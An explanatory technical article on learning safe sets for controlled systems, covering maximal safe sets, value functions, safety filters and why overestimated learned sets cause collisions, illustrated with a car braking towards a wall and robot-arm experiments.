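# Learning Safe Sets: Exact Boundaries, Inner Approximations and the Cost of Overestimation

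## What a safe set is and why there is a largest one

In control theory and robotics, a safe set is a collection of states from which a controller can keep a system out of failure for as long as required. Engineers use safe sets to decide when to override a controller they do not fully trust, such as a neural network trained to drive or a novice flying a drone. The controller operates freely inside the set, and a safety mechanism takes over at the edge. A larger set leaves more room to act, but a set that is too large includes states from which no controller can prevent failure. Engineers can work out the largest safe set by hand for very simple systems, but for most others they have to approximate it, often by training a model on data. The approximation will contain errors, and much of the research is about whether it should leave out safe states or include unsafe ones.

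### A car and a wall

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future actions, determines its future behaviour. For a car driving straight towards a wall, the state consists of the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. An action is what the controller chooses at each moment, here how hard to brake or accelerate. The dynamics are the rule by which the state and action produce the next state. For this car, d shrinks at rate v, and full braking reduces v by 5 m/s every second. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, which for the car are those with d below zero, where its front bumper would be inside the wall.

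A car braking fully from speed v takes v/5 seconds to stop and averages v/2 on the way, so it needs v²/10 metres. From 25 m/s (90 km/h), that is 62.5 metres. If the car is only 40 metres from the wall at that speed, it hits the wall two seconds later at 15 m/s, even if the driver brakes at once. During those two seconds the car is outside the failure set, but no action can keep it out. From 20 m/s, it would have stopped with its bumper at the wall. No controller can do better than full braking, so the car can avoid a wall d metres away exactly when v² ≤ 10d.

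Robot planners call the states from which a crash must follow the region of inevitable collision. LaValle (2020) shows in *The region of inevitable collision* that this region grows with the square of the speed for a point mass heading at an obstacle, but is no larger than the obstacle for a system that can stop instantly. *Inevitable collision states* also covers moving obstacles. Braking is the simplest case, but steering can pose the same problem. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues describe a car whose steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road but may already be unable to stay on it.

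### Invariance

A set is invariant if, from every state in it, some choice of actions keeps the system in it forever. (Control theorists call this "control invariant" and use "invariant" for a set that the system never leaves under one fixed controller.) A safe set is an invariant set that contains no failure state. If the task lasts only a limited time, a weaker definition is enough. Over a finite horizon, a safe set is a set of states from which the controller can avoid failure until the horizon ends. The car at 40 metres and 25 m/s is safe over a horizon of one second but not over three.

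The states with v² ≤ 10d form an invariant set. Under full braking, 10d falls by 10v per second, and v² falls by 2v × 5, which is also 10v per second. The difference between them therefore stays constant, so a car that starts on the edge of the set stays on the edge until it stops, and a car that starts inside remains inside. This is an instance of Nagumo's 1942 theorem, which Wabersich and colleagues use as the basis of their simplest safety mechanism. The theorem applies to a set of states where some smooth function h is at least zero, with a gradient that does not vanish on the edge. A given controller keeps the system inside the set if and only if h is not decreasing at any state on the edge. For the car, h is 10d − v², and its rate of change under full braking is zero.

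### The largest safe set

The car has many safe sets. The states in which it stands still form one, since it can keep the brakes on. The states with v² ≤ 8d form another. One of the car's safe sets contains all the others, which is true of safe sets in general and takes a few lines to prove.

The union of any collection of safe sets is also safe. Any state x in the union belongs to some safe set S in the collection, so some sequence of actions starting from x keeps the system inside S forever. Since S is part of the union, the same actions keep the system inside the union. The union also contains no failure states, because none of the sets does. The union of all safe sets is therefore safe, and since it contains every safe set, it is the maximal safe set.

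The union of all safe sets contains every state from which some sequence of actions keeps the system clear of failure forever. The states along that path form a safe set by themselves, so they belong to the union.

Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite Time Reachability*, proved an early version of the result for systems with disturbances, where the chosen action has to keep the state in the set whatever the disturbance. The same union argument applies. The maximal safe set depends on which actions are available and which disturbances are possible. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) includes the result that a set that is invariant for one range of actions and disturbances stays invariant if the range of actions grows or the range of disturbances shrinks, so better brakes, for example, can enlarge the maximal safe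 set but cannot shrink it.

Aubin's viability theory was developed for different problems but leads to the same set. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) considers economies and living systems, where prediction is hopeless and it is more useful to find the paths that stay within given limits, such as a limited supply of goods. The viability kernel is the set of starting states that have at least one such path. *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin et al., 2011) defines it for a broad class of systems. "Viability kernel", "maximal control invariant set" and "maximal safe set" mean the same thing here.

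The proof that a largest safe set exists relies on letting the set take any shape. Legat and Jungers (2021), in *Geometric control of algebraic systems*, study a mass on a line whose position, speed and acceleration must all stay between −1 and 1. They find the maximal set by hand, and its edge, where the mass is moving outwards, is a braking curve much like the car's. When they require the set to be an ellipsoid, however, there is no well-defined largest one, because the union of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. A method that searches only among ellipsoids may therefore have to choose which safe states to give up.

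A subset of the maximal safe set is not always a safe set itself. Consider the rule "at least 10 metres from the wall and no faster than 10 m/s". Every state that obeys it satisfies v² ≤ 10d, so the car can still stop before hitting the wall. But a car at exactly 10 metres and 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop, so it must leave the set even though it can stop safely. A controller required to stay in the set would have no valid action at that point. The rule v² ≤ 8d does define a safe set, because full braking lowers v² by 10v per second while 8d falls by only 8v. A smaller set therefore needs its own check for invariance, and removing doubtful states one by one can destroy that property.

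### The value function

The value function grades states by how safe they are. It starts from a margin ℓ(x), which measures how far the state x is from the failure set and is negative inside it. For the car the margin is just d. The value V(x) is the worst margin that the system will meet under the best control:

V(x) = max over action sequences of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t)) ]

For each sequence of actions from a given starting state, the formula finds the smallest margin the system ever has. V is the largest such margin over all sequences. If V is zero or more, the controller can avoid failure forever, and if it is negative, failure is certain. The maximal safe set is therefore the set of states where V is nonnegative.

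For the car, full braking is the best sequence and V = d − v²/10. At 40 metres, a speed of 10 m/s gives a value of 30 metres, 20 m/s gives zero, and 25 m/s gives −22.5 metres, so at 25 m/s the car would need another 22.5 metres to stop. Wabersich and colleagues add that for every ε ≥ 0, the states with V ≥ ε also form an invariant set. In the car example, setting ε to 2 is equivalent to moving the wall two metres nearer. The true value function therefore gives a family of smaller sets that a controller can stay inside, and engineers use ε as a buffer against numerical error.

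Nobody computes V by trying out every sequence of actions. For a system that moves in steps, the value satisfies an equation of its own:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over actions of V(next state) }

The worst margin from here on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin from the next state on. A computer can begin with a guess and apply the equation repeatedly until V stops changing. However, the equation can have several solutions. If ℓ never drops below −1, then the constant function −1 also satisfies it, and under that solution no state is safe. Wabersich and colleagues report the same problem for the continuous-time equation. The usual remedies are to discount the future or to compute over a long but finite horizon.

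When there are disturbances, the definition becomes a game. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the standard method for computing V, uses two aircraft as its example. The failure set contains the states in which the aircraft are less than five miles apart horizontally, the separation that US regulators require. One aircraft steers to maximise the margin. The analysis assumes that the other steers to minimise it and can respond instantly to what the first one does. This assumption covers the worst thing the other pilot might do, even if that pilot isn't hostile. The states from which the worst case leads to failure make up what the tutorial calls the "effective" unsafe set.

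### The safety filter

A safety filter uses the safe set to decide when to override the nominal controller, which pursues the task without regard to the set. If the controller's action would take the system out of the set, the filter blocks it and switches to a backup policy. The least restrictive filter allows every action while V is positive and switches only when V reaches zero. In the car example, the driver may accelerate or coast as long as v² is below 10d, and the filter brakes fully when v² reaches 10d.

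That description assumes continuous monitoring, but a real filter checks at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second and finds the car at 40.1 metres and 20 m/s, just inside the set. If the driver holds that speed, by the next check the car is at 38.1 metres and needs 40 metres to stop. In practice, therefore, the filter intervenes at some small positive ε. Switching back and forth at the edge can also make the controls chatter. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a smoother variant, which at the edge picks the safe action closest to the nominal controller's choice.

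A comparison by Wabersich and colleagues on a simulated inverted pendulum shows how much the size of the safe set matters. For six seconds the nominal input applied full torque, reversing direction every two seconds, which would have broken the limits on angle and speed. A safe set built around a simple linear controller covered only a small part of the permitted states, and its filter intervened heavily. The set from the value function was larger, and its filter intervened less. By the union argument, every safe set lies inside the maximal one, so a filter that keeps the system in a smaller set can only intervene sooner. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) makes the same point about certificates (functions that prove a set safe once certain inequalities have been checked) for a robot that follows a fixed motion policy.

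A "least restrictive" filter waits as long as it can before intervening, but it doesn't necessarily interfere as little as possible overall. In the pendulum test, an idealised filter with access to all the future inputs, which no real filter has, overrode them for about the first two seconds and then never again. In total, it changed the input far less than any of the practical filters did.

### Inner and outer approximations

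An inner approximation is a set that lies inside the maximal safe set. An outer approximation contains the maximal safe set and possibly some unsafe states too. Iterative methods can approach the maximal safe set from either side, and *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) calls these approaches "outside-in" and "inside-out". An outside-in algorithm starts with every state outside the failure set, removes those from which the system cannot stay safe for one step, then those from which it cannot stay safe for two, and so on. If it stops early, what remains is an outer approximation. Even running it forever may not produce the maximal safe set. Bertsekas constructed systems in which a controller can keep the system safe for any number of steps fixed in advance but not indefinitely, and he gave a compactness condition that rules such cases out. An inside-out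 algorithm starts with a small set already known to be invariant and grows it, so stopping early leaves an inner approximation.

A learned set may neither contain the largest safe set nor lie inside it, since it can miss safe states in one place and include unsafe ones in another. An unsafe state that the learned set includes is a false-safe state, and a safe state that it leaves out is a false-unsafe state. Papers use different names for these errors. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) uses "false positive" for a state wrongly called safe, while papers that treat danger as the thing to detect call the same error a "false negative".

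Recovery is the share of the maximal safe set that a learned set covers. For the car, the rule v² ≤ 8d permits 17.9 m/s at 40 metres, while the maximal safe set permits 20 m/s. Over any range of distances starting at the wall, the rule covers 89% of the maximal safe set and contains no false-safe states. A learner that overestimated the brakes might produce v² ≤ 12d instead. That set has 100% recovery, but about 9% of its states are false-safe, and a driver who trusts it at 40 metres and 21 m/s will hit the wall at 6.4 m/s.

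If recovery is the only metric, a method can therefore score well by overestimating the safe set. It can just as easily avoid all false-safe states by returning an empty set. For this reason, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) argues that researchers should report the false-safe rate together with a measure of how much safe volume the set provides.

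Measuring recovery requires knowing the true set. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) computes it on a grid for a simple car model with three state variables. This is infeasible for a quadrotor with ten, so the paper approximates the true set with the states from which at least one of about a thousand sampled control sequences misses every obstacle.

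## Why the exact boundary is hard to learn

To learn a safe set from data, an engineer collects states, labels each one safe or unsafe, and trains a model to draw the boundary between them. The labels are hard to get right because safety depends on all future time and on every action the controller could take. Even with perfect labels, the number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. An engineer who knows the dynamics can compute the set instead of sampling it, but the computation grows just as quickly.

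### What a trial run can show

For example, a system might have a single state variable x and next state 2x + u, where the controller picks u between −1 and 1. The system fails when x goes above 10 or below −10. From x = 1, the controller can choose u = −1 at every step and stay at 1 forever. From any x above 1, the excess over 1 doubles at each step even under the best control, so x eventually passes 10. By symmetry, the maximal safe set is the interval from −1 to 1.

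From x = 1.001, the best control avoids failure for 13 steps and fails on the 14th. An engineer who runs 13-step trials and labels a state safe whenever its trial avoids failure will mislabel this one. Longer trials narrow the strip of mislabelled states but never remove it, since the states nearest the boundary take the longest to fail.

A trial proves a state safe if it ends somewhere the system can stay forever. For the car driving at a wall, that is a standstill with the brakes on. For a robot arm, it is any position the motors can hold against gravity.

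A trajectory that ends in failure does not prove that its starting state is unsafe. At 40 metres and 15 m/s the car needs only 22.5 metres to stop, but it will still hit the wall if the driver never brakes. To show that a state is unsafe, one has to show that every sequence of actions fails. Engineers who have a model of the dynamics use an optimisation solver to search for a trajectory from the sampled state to a standstill. If the solver finds one, every state along it is safe. La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023), in *VBOC*, point out that a trajectory may still exist when the solver finds none, although most researchers assume that it doesn't.

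Labelling unfinished trials safe creates false-safe states, which can cause crashes, while labelling failed searches unsafe creates false-unsafe states, which only restrict what the system can do.

Labels can also come from simulations, experiments or a database of past operation, as Chakrabarty, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) note in *Active Learning for Estimating Reachable Sets for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*. Experiments and past records don't require a model, but they show only what one particular controller did. A set learned from them describes where that controller stays safe, and may be much smaller than the maximal safe set.

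### How many samples a boundary needs

Suppose now that every label is correct, and that a unit cube of states is divided into cells with sides of 0.05. In two dimensions, a flat boundary across the cube passes through about 20 cells. In six dimensions, it passes through about 20⁵, or 3.2 million. A boundary in d dimensions has room for about (1/ε)^(d−1) separate patches of width ε. *Minimax Estimation of the Volume of a Set with Smooth Boundary* (2016) uses this count to put dents in a ball. The boundary can have a dent in one patch and none in the next, so a learner cannot detect a dent that contains none of its samples.

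Smoothness helps, because a narrow dent in a smooth boundary has to be shallow. Let γ measure the smoothness, so that a dent of width w is at most about w^γ deep. With γ = 1 the boundary has limited slope, and with γ = 2 it also has limited curvature. If γ = 2, a dent 0.05 deep must be about 0.22 wide, and a six-dimensional boundary has room for only about 1,800 of them. Random samples land within 0.05 of the boundary about one time in 20, so the learner needs roughly 36,000 samples to check every patch. In two dimensions it needs about 90. (These figures ignore constant factors.)

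The general formula follows in the same way. A dent of width w has a volume of about w^(d−1) × w^γ, and n random samples will miss dents with a volume below about 1/n. The widest dent they miss has w = n^(−1/(γ+d−1)), and its depth is the remaining error:

error ≈ n^(−γ/(γ+d−1))

This is the minimax rate, the fastest rate of error reduction that any method can guarantee for every set with a boundary that smooth. Mammen and Tsybakov (1995), in *Asymptotical Minimax Recovery of Sets with Smooth Boundaries*, derived optimal rates for black-and-white pictures, where the black region represents the safe set. For γ = 1 the formula gives n^(−1/d), the rate that *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) credits to them. For γ = 2 it matches the rate of (log n/n)^(2/(d+1)) in *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021), apart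 from a logarithmic factor. At γ = 2, halving the error takes 2.8 times as many samples in two dimensions and 11 times as many in six.

Learning the boundary takes many more samples when labels are unreliable. Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, studied labels that are close to a coin toss near the boundary. Earlier work by Korostelev and Tsybakov inspired their lower bounds. Their exponent is α/(2 + α + αρ), where ρ = (d−1)/γ and α measures how abruptly the labels switch. As α grows, the exponent approaches the one for perfect labels. At α = 1, where the odds change steadily across the boundary, the six-dimensional example needs about 14 million samples instead of 36,000.

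A learner can do better by choosing where to sample. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes Castro and Nowak's strategy, which divides the boundary into patches, draws a line through each, and searches along the line for the point where the label changes. The boundary's smoothness then determines where it lies in the rest of the patch. With perfect labels, about five queries locate the point to within 0.05, so 1,800 patches take about 9,000 queries. In *K-nn active learning under local smoothness condition* (2019), the rate for this strategy approaches n^(−γ/(d−1)) as the labels become sharp. The samples no longer have to fill the space around the boundary, but the number of patches still grows exponentially with d.

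Minimax rates apply to the hardest set in a class, and a particular set may be far easier to learn. A set with a few flat sides takes only a few numbers to describe, and a controller that only approaches one part of the boundary does not need to know the rest.

### The shrinking iteration

When the dynamics are known, engineers can run the outside-in algorithm described earlier, which needs no labels. It starts from Ω₀, the states outside the failure set, and applies one rule in each round:

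Ωₖ₊₁ = the states in Ωₖ from which some action leads back into Ωₖ

For the doubling system, Ω₀ is the interval from −10 to 10. The controller can keep the next state in Ω₀ only if x is between −5.5 and 5.5, so that interval is Ω₁. The next two intervals extend to ±3.25 and ±2.125. Each round halves the distance to the true boundary.

The iteration never removes a safe state. The maximal safe set S contains no failure states, so it lies inside Ω₀. If S lies inside Ωₖ, then every state in S has an action that keeps it in S, and therefore in Ωₖ, so S also lies inside Ωₖ₊₁. By induction, S lies inside every Ωₖ.

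Stopping the iteration early leaves an outer approximation of the safe set, because every state removed so far is certainly unsafe, but a state that remains may be safe or may just take longer to fail. For the car at 40 metres, with one-second rounds, the speed limit is 42.5 m/s after the first round, 25 m/s after the second, 20.8 m/s after the third, and the correct 20 m/s only after the fourth. A filter that used the set from the second round would let the driver reach 24 m/s at 40 metres, and the car would crash.

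The number of rounds depends on the system. A car with a top speed of 50 m/s needs ten, since by then every car has either stopped or hit the wall. *Failure-Aware Iterative Learning of State-Control Invariant Sets* (Amine, Kokolakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a textbook for the claim that the iteration finishes in finitely many rounds for any linear system with flat-sided constraints. The doubling system is a counterexample. It is linear and its constraints are intervals, but after k rounds the boundary is at 1 + 9/2ᵏ, which never reaches 1.

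Each round also takes a lot of time and memory. In one dimension the sets are intervals, but for a general nonlinear system a computer has to store them on a grid and test actions at every grid point. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 points. An arm with three joints has six state variables and needs a trillion points, or four terabytes at four bytes each. La Rocca and colleagues identify this exponential growth in time and memory as the main limitation of the classical viability-kernel algorithm. A neural network can replace the grid and save memory, but its errors can remove safe states, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an outer approximation.

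### Cutting away states after failures

The shrinking iteration needs a model of the dynamics to determine which states to keep. Amine and colleagues' algorithm, FAIL, runs much the same iteration from observed failures instead. It works for noise-free linear systems whose constraints have flat sides. It tracks state-action pairs rather than states alone, because a failure after action u in state x could mean that x was unsafe or only that u was the wrong choice.

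The test system is an object on a line with position p and speed s. Each step adds the speed to the position and the action u to the speed. The position must stay within ±15, the speed within ±10 and the action within ±5. Suppose the object is at p = 10 with s = 8. Its next position is 18, which breaks the limit of 15. The algorithm isn't given the dynamics, only that the next position is a linear combination of p, s and u. From three independent observations it can solve for the coefficients and find that the next position is p + s. It then adds the constraint p + s ≤ 15.

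This one cut removes every state that would break the same limit at the next step, and the edge of the cut becomes a new limit. To stay within the new limit one step later, the object must satisfy p + 2s + u ≤ 15. Since u can't go below −5, states with p + 2s above 20 have no acceptable action, so they are removed too. A "failure" at this stage may only mean leaving the current learned set. The first failures are real, though, and the method assumes that someone can reset the system after each one.

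In the experiment, the algorithm learned eight cuts from six failing trajectories in 0.035 seconds. Together with the six original constraints, these cuts defined the same set that the team had computed from the true dynamics. Few systems have safe sets this simple. For those that do, the method avoids the sample counts of the minimax results because each failure determines an entire flat side.

Before convergence, the learned set is always an outer approximation: it contains every safe state, and its only errors are unsafe states counted as safe. The algorithm declares convergence and stops when up to 1,200 random trajectories produce no exit, which makes a remaining unsafe corner unlikely but does not rule it out. The proof that the algorithm finishes in finitely many steps assumes that finitely many cuts are enough, which is false for the doubling system. Noisy measurements would make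 the coefficients slightly wrong, and a cut could then remove safe states as well.

### Sampling near the boundary

Active sampling does not require the boundary to be flat. In the method of Chakrabarty and colleagues, a classifier trained on a few labelled states estimates the probability that each unlabelled state is safe. The algorithm then picks a batch of dissimilar states whose probabilities are close to one half, obtains their labels and retrains the classifier.

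One test of the algorithm used a nonlinear system with two state variables and a solver to provide the labels. Only 8 of the first 105 states were safe, so a learner that sampled at random would have used most of its labels far from the boundary. After ten rounds of 100 queries, nearly half of the labelled states were safe, and the resulting classifier was more accurate than one trained on ten times as many random samples. On a standard measure of classifier accuracy with a maximum of 1, the full method, which also spread its queries out, scored 0.957, compared with 0.924 when the algorithm chose queries by uncertainty alone.

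The method guarantees that each batch of queries achieves at least 63% of the highest possible score for informativeness. This doesn't ensure that the learned set is close to the true one, and the paper leaves guarantees on learning quality outside its scope. At any point during training, the learned set may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation.

To obtain an inner approximation, Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest tightening the classifier's threshold until the set contains no training or validation state labeled unsafe. This excludes the labeled unsafe states, but a guarantee for the states between the samples requires further assumptions about the shape of the set.

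### Computing boundary states directly

At 40 metres, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is 20 m/s. Computing that speed gives a boundary state without any unsafe examples. VBOC (Viability-Boundary Optimal Control) does the same for robot arms. It picks the joint angles and the direction of motion at random, and a solver then finds the highest starting speed from which the arm can come to rest without breaking any limit.

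The solution must lie on the boundary. If it were strictly inside the safe set, a slightly faster start would also be safe, and the solver could have improved its answer. This reasoning holds even if the solver finds only a local optimum, and the method never has to infer that a state is unsafe from a failed search.

The method relies on there being just one boundary point in each direction. La Rocca and colleagues prove this for arms whose motors can hold them still against gravity in any position. If an arm can safely follow a path from some starting speed, it can follow the same path in slow motion from a lower one. The torque it needs then lies between the torque for the original motion and the torque for holding still, and the motors can supply both.

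A neural network can therefore learn the highest safe speed as a function of the joint angles and the direction of motion. For an arm with three joints, the state has six dimensions, but the network's input has only five because it leaves out the speed. This is similar to Castro and Nowak's strategy of finding one threshold per line, but it uses an optimiser instead of a search. VBOC also gets more data from each solution, because a trajectory that starts on the boundary stays on it at least until it touches one of the limits. The car also stays on the boundary under full braking.

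La Rocca and colleagues compared VBOC with the active sampling algorithm of Chakrabarty and colleagues and a neural version of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the usual way to compute the value function. They tested the methods on pendulums with one, two and three links, whose joints could turn at up to 10 radians per second. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the highest safe speed, in radians per second.

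| State variables | VBOC | Active sampling | Hamilton-Jacobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.0 |

The Hamilton-Jacobi method retrains its network at every iteration on the previous iteration's output, so its errors build up. In six dimensions it could use only 12 points per variable, and its error of 4.0 makes the result useless. Active sampling took six hours to reach an accuracy that VBOC reached in under 30 minutes, a larger gap than the factor of six reported in the paper's abstract.

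VBOC still scales exponentially. Its error grew more than eightfold between two and six dimensions, and in six dimensions it was twice as large on new states as on the training data. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) later applied a modified version to a commercial robot arm. Generating the data took about 10 hours for four moving joints and about 72 hours for five, though the five-joint setting also had more obstacle checks. For experiments on the real arm, which has six joints, they reused the five-joint set and required the last joint to be still whenever the safety constraint applied.

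The training states are on the boundary, up to the solver's tolerance. If the solver's time horizon is too short, it finds the boundary of a smaller set, the states from which the arm can stop within that time. This error is safe. The network is less reliable because it may overestimate or underestimate the highest safe speed between the training states, so the learned set is neither an inner nor an outer approximation. The method also assumes that a state is safe only if the system can come to rest from it. That is reasonable for a robot arm but not for an aeroplane, which has to keep moving to stay in the air.

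### Using the learned boundary in a controller

*Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca et al., 2023) guards against overestimates by reducing the network's predicted speed limit by a fixed percentage. For the car, a reduction of about 10.6% would turn the exact rule v² ≤ 10d into v² ≤ 8d, which is also a safe set. For a robot arm, a reduced set may lie inside the maximal safe set without being invariant, so the controller needs a way to cope when it cannot stay in the reduced set.

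The controller uses model predictive control, which means it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The usual safety rule is that each plan must end in an invariant set, because otherwise there may be no acceptable plan at the next step. The receding-constraint version instead relies on any planned state that lies in the learned set. Suppose this state is 20 steps away. At the next step the controller requires the state 19 steps away to be in the set, then 18, while trying to find a plan that also ends in the set. When it finds one, the countdown restarts. If the countdown runs out, the controller computes a path to a standstill and follows it. This emergency stop requires the learned set to be an inner approximation, but not to be invariant.

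In 100 simulated runs with a three-joint arm and a target close to a joint limit, a controller with no safe set broke a limit 31 times. Another controller required each plan to end in the learned set and could also make an emergency stop. With a 2% margin, it failed 22 times and the receding version failed 5 times. With a 10% margin, they failed 9 and 3 times. The simulation gave the receding version more time to compute its emergency stop than a real robot would have had. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) improved safety further by solving several planning problems at once, each with the safe-set requirement at a different step.

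The 2023 paper also contained a proof that the receding version would always find a plan if the system could return to the learned set within a fixed number of steps. Lunardi and colleagues corrected the proof in 2026 because the planned state in the set can change each time the controller replans, so the system might never be able to return in the number of steps left. The corrected proof requires one return time that works for every state in the set.

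They then measured how far their learned sets were from being invariant, using 100,000 states close to each boundary. The solver could not find a way to stay in the set from 0.91% of the states with four joints and 0.72% with five. When they allowed the system to leave and come back within 45 steps, these figures fell to 0.62% and 0.52%. The true percentages may be lower, since a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists.

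Even so, in 400 simulated runs with four moving joints, the receding version's failure rate fell below 2% only at margins above 30%. The margin has to cover the network's largest overestimates, not its average error, and the fast solver in the controller did not enforce the safe-set constraint exactly. A 30% margin shortens the safe range of speeds in every direction, so with four joints it leaves only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the learned set's volume.

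## How learned sets come to include unsafe states, and what follows

If an engineer records the car's braking deceleration as 6 m/s² instead of the true 5, the learned set will be v² ≤ 12d, which includes states from which the car cannot avoid hitting the wall. An error of the same size in the other direction, recording 4 m/s², gives v² ≤ 8d, which contains only safe states.

Nagumo's condition fails at the edge of the overestimated set. Under full braking, 12d falls by 12v per second while v² falls by only 10v, so the car leaves the set and the backup policy cannot brake any harder to prevent it.

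The dangerous set nevertheless scores higher on common accuracy measures. When speed is plotted against distance from 0 to 40 metres, the true set has an area of 533 units. The overestimate adds 51 units of unsafe states, and the underestimate leaves out 56 units of safe ones. Intersection over union, which divides the overlap of the learned and true sets by the area they cover together, is 0.913 for the overestimate and 0.894 for the underestimate. The F1 score, which also treats both errors alike, is 0.954 for the overestimate and 0.944 for the underestimate.

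*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.984 for a safety monitor that works from camera images. If "safe" is the class being scored, a set would get about this score if it missed 3% of the safe states and contained no unsafe ones, or if it contained every safe state but 3% of the states in it were unsafe.

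### Why a thin strip matters

A least restrictive filter does nothing until the system reaches the edge of the learned set. Suppose a driver approaches the wall at a steady 20 m/s. With the overestimated set, the filter brakes at 33.3 metres, but the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 8.2 m/s. A driver who relies on the filter hits the wall at 41% of the approach speed, whatever that speed is, even though only 9% of the states in the set are false-safe.

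A more accurate set makes the crashes milder but no less frequent. If the engineer overestimates the brakes by 1%, only 0.5% of the set is false-safe. The driver at 20 m/s still hits the wall, now at 2 m/s. That may only dent a bumper, but other failures have no mild version. A vase pushed slightly past its tipping point still falls over.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) confirms that no fixed policy can guarantee safety once the system is in the strip. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) identifies small errors in the value function as a weakness of filters that intervene only at the boundary.

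Entering the strip often helps the nominal controller do its task. The quickest way to drive up to the wall and stop is to brake as late as possible, so a controller trained to save time will use whatever part of the strip the filter allows. Training the controller together with its filter may make it enter the strip less often. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies trained this way learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. That should keep a controller away from the edge when overrides slow it down, but not when braking late is still faster.

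Tests from randomly chosen states can understate the risk near obstacles. In a simulated experiment in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, a quadrotor using one learned model collided in 0.11% of all runs, but in 1.34% of those that started within half a metre of an obstacle. The backup policy can also fail from states that are safe. In the same experiment, only 0.7% of another model's learned safe set lay outside a reference safe set, yet the quadrotor collided in 13% of runs under that model's own backup policy.

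If the size of the value error is known, a margin can remove the strip. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) shows that when the learned value is at most ε too high, raising the filter's threshold by ε keeps out every false-safe state, though its experiments leave the threshold at zero. For the car with overestimated brakes, the error is v²/60 metres, which reaches 8 metres at the fastest state the set allows within 40 metres of the wall. A margin of 8 metres would prevent every crash in that range, but it would also forbid parking within 8 metres of the wall. Finding ε is hard because the errors have several causes, and some of the errors are largest where there is no data.

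### Data with few failures

Failures are expensive to record, and most training data comes from controllers meant to avoid them. If every recorded driver keeps v² below 8d, every state in the data is labeled safe. The rules v² ≤ 10d and v² ≤ 12d then fit the data equally well, as does a rule that classifies every state as safe.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, faced this problem with a robot arm that plays Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. They recorded 720 attempts, including 90 failures, but a tower can fall in many more than 90 ways.

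Weighting failures more heavily helps only with the kinds of failure in the training data. Nakamura and colleagues average the training penalty separately over safe and failed examples, so a few failures count as much as thousands of safe images, but the penalty still has no term for a collapse that never happened during data collection.

Skilled operators can make the gap worse. They avoid both crashes and the states from which a crash must follow, so their records contain less data near the boundary that the learner has to find.

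### Taking the maximum of noisy estimates

The value function assumes the best action, so a learner has to estimate the value of each action and take the largest estimate. This tends to overestimate the state's value, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose a state is doomed and every action has a true value of −1 metre. Each estimate is independently 2 metres too high or too low with equal probability, so it is either +1 or −3. With one action, the learner classifies the state as safe half the time. With two, it does so three quarters of the time, because only one estimate has to be high. With ten, it does so 99.9% of the time.

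*A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives this bias for Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of actions. The training target for each state includes the estimate for the next state, so small biases can accumulate along a trajectory.

In the safety version, the target is the smaller of the present margin ℓ(x) and the best next value, so overestimation can't push it above ℓ(x). A state already inside the failure set therefore can't receive a positive target. But a car 40 metres from the wall has a present margin of 40 metres at any speed, so its target can still be far too high when it is moving too fast to stop.

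A filter that searches only a sample of the possible actions may miss the best one, which makes it more cautious. *Safe Score Matching* uses such a search but notes that the caution applies only to the filter's check, not to the learned values. Fitting the value equation as an equality can add another optimistic bias.

### Combining single-obstacle sets

A warehouse robot constantly meets new arrangements of obstacles, and computing a new safe set for each one is slow. One shortcut is to compute the safe set for a single obstacle in advance and reuse it for every obstacle. The filter then classifies a state as safe if it is safe with respect to each obstacle separately.

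Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and a truck without brakes is following 10 metres behind at the same speed. The car could stop 10 metres short of the wall if there were no truck, or hold its speed and stay 10 metres ahead of the truck if there were no wall. Both values are 10 metres, so the filter approves the state. But the car is between the truck and the wall, which the truck will reach in three seconds, so the car cannot avoid a collision.

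The union of safe sets is always safe, but this example shows that the intersection may not be. The actions that keep the system in one set can take it out of another. In terms of values, the margin to a group of obstacles is the smallest of the individual margins. The worst margin along any path therefore can't be larger for the group than for a single member, which gives

V(all obstacles) ≤ min over obstacles k of V(obstacle k)

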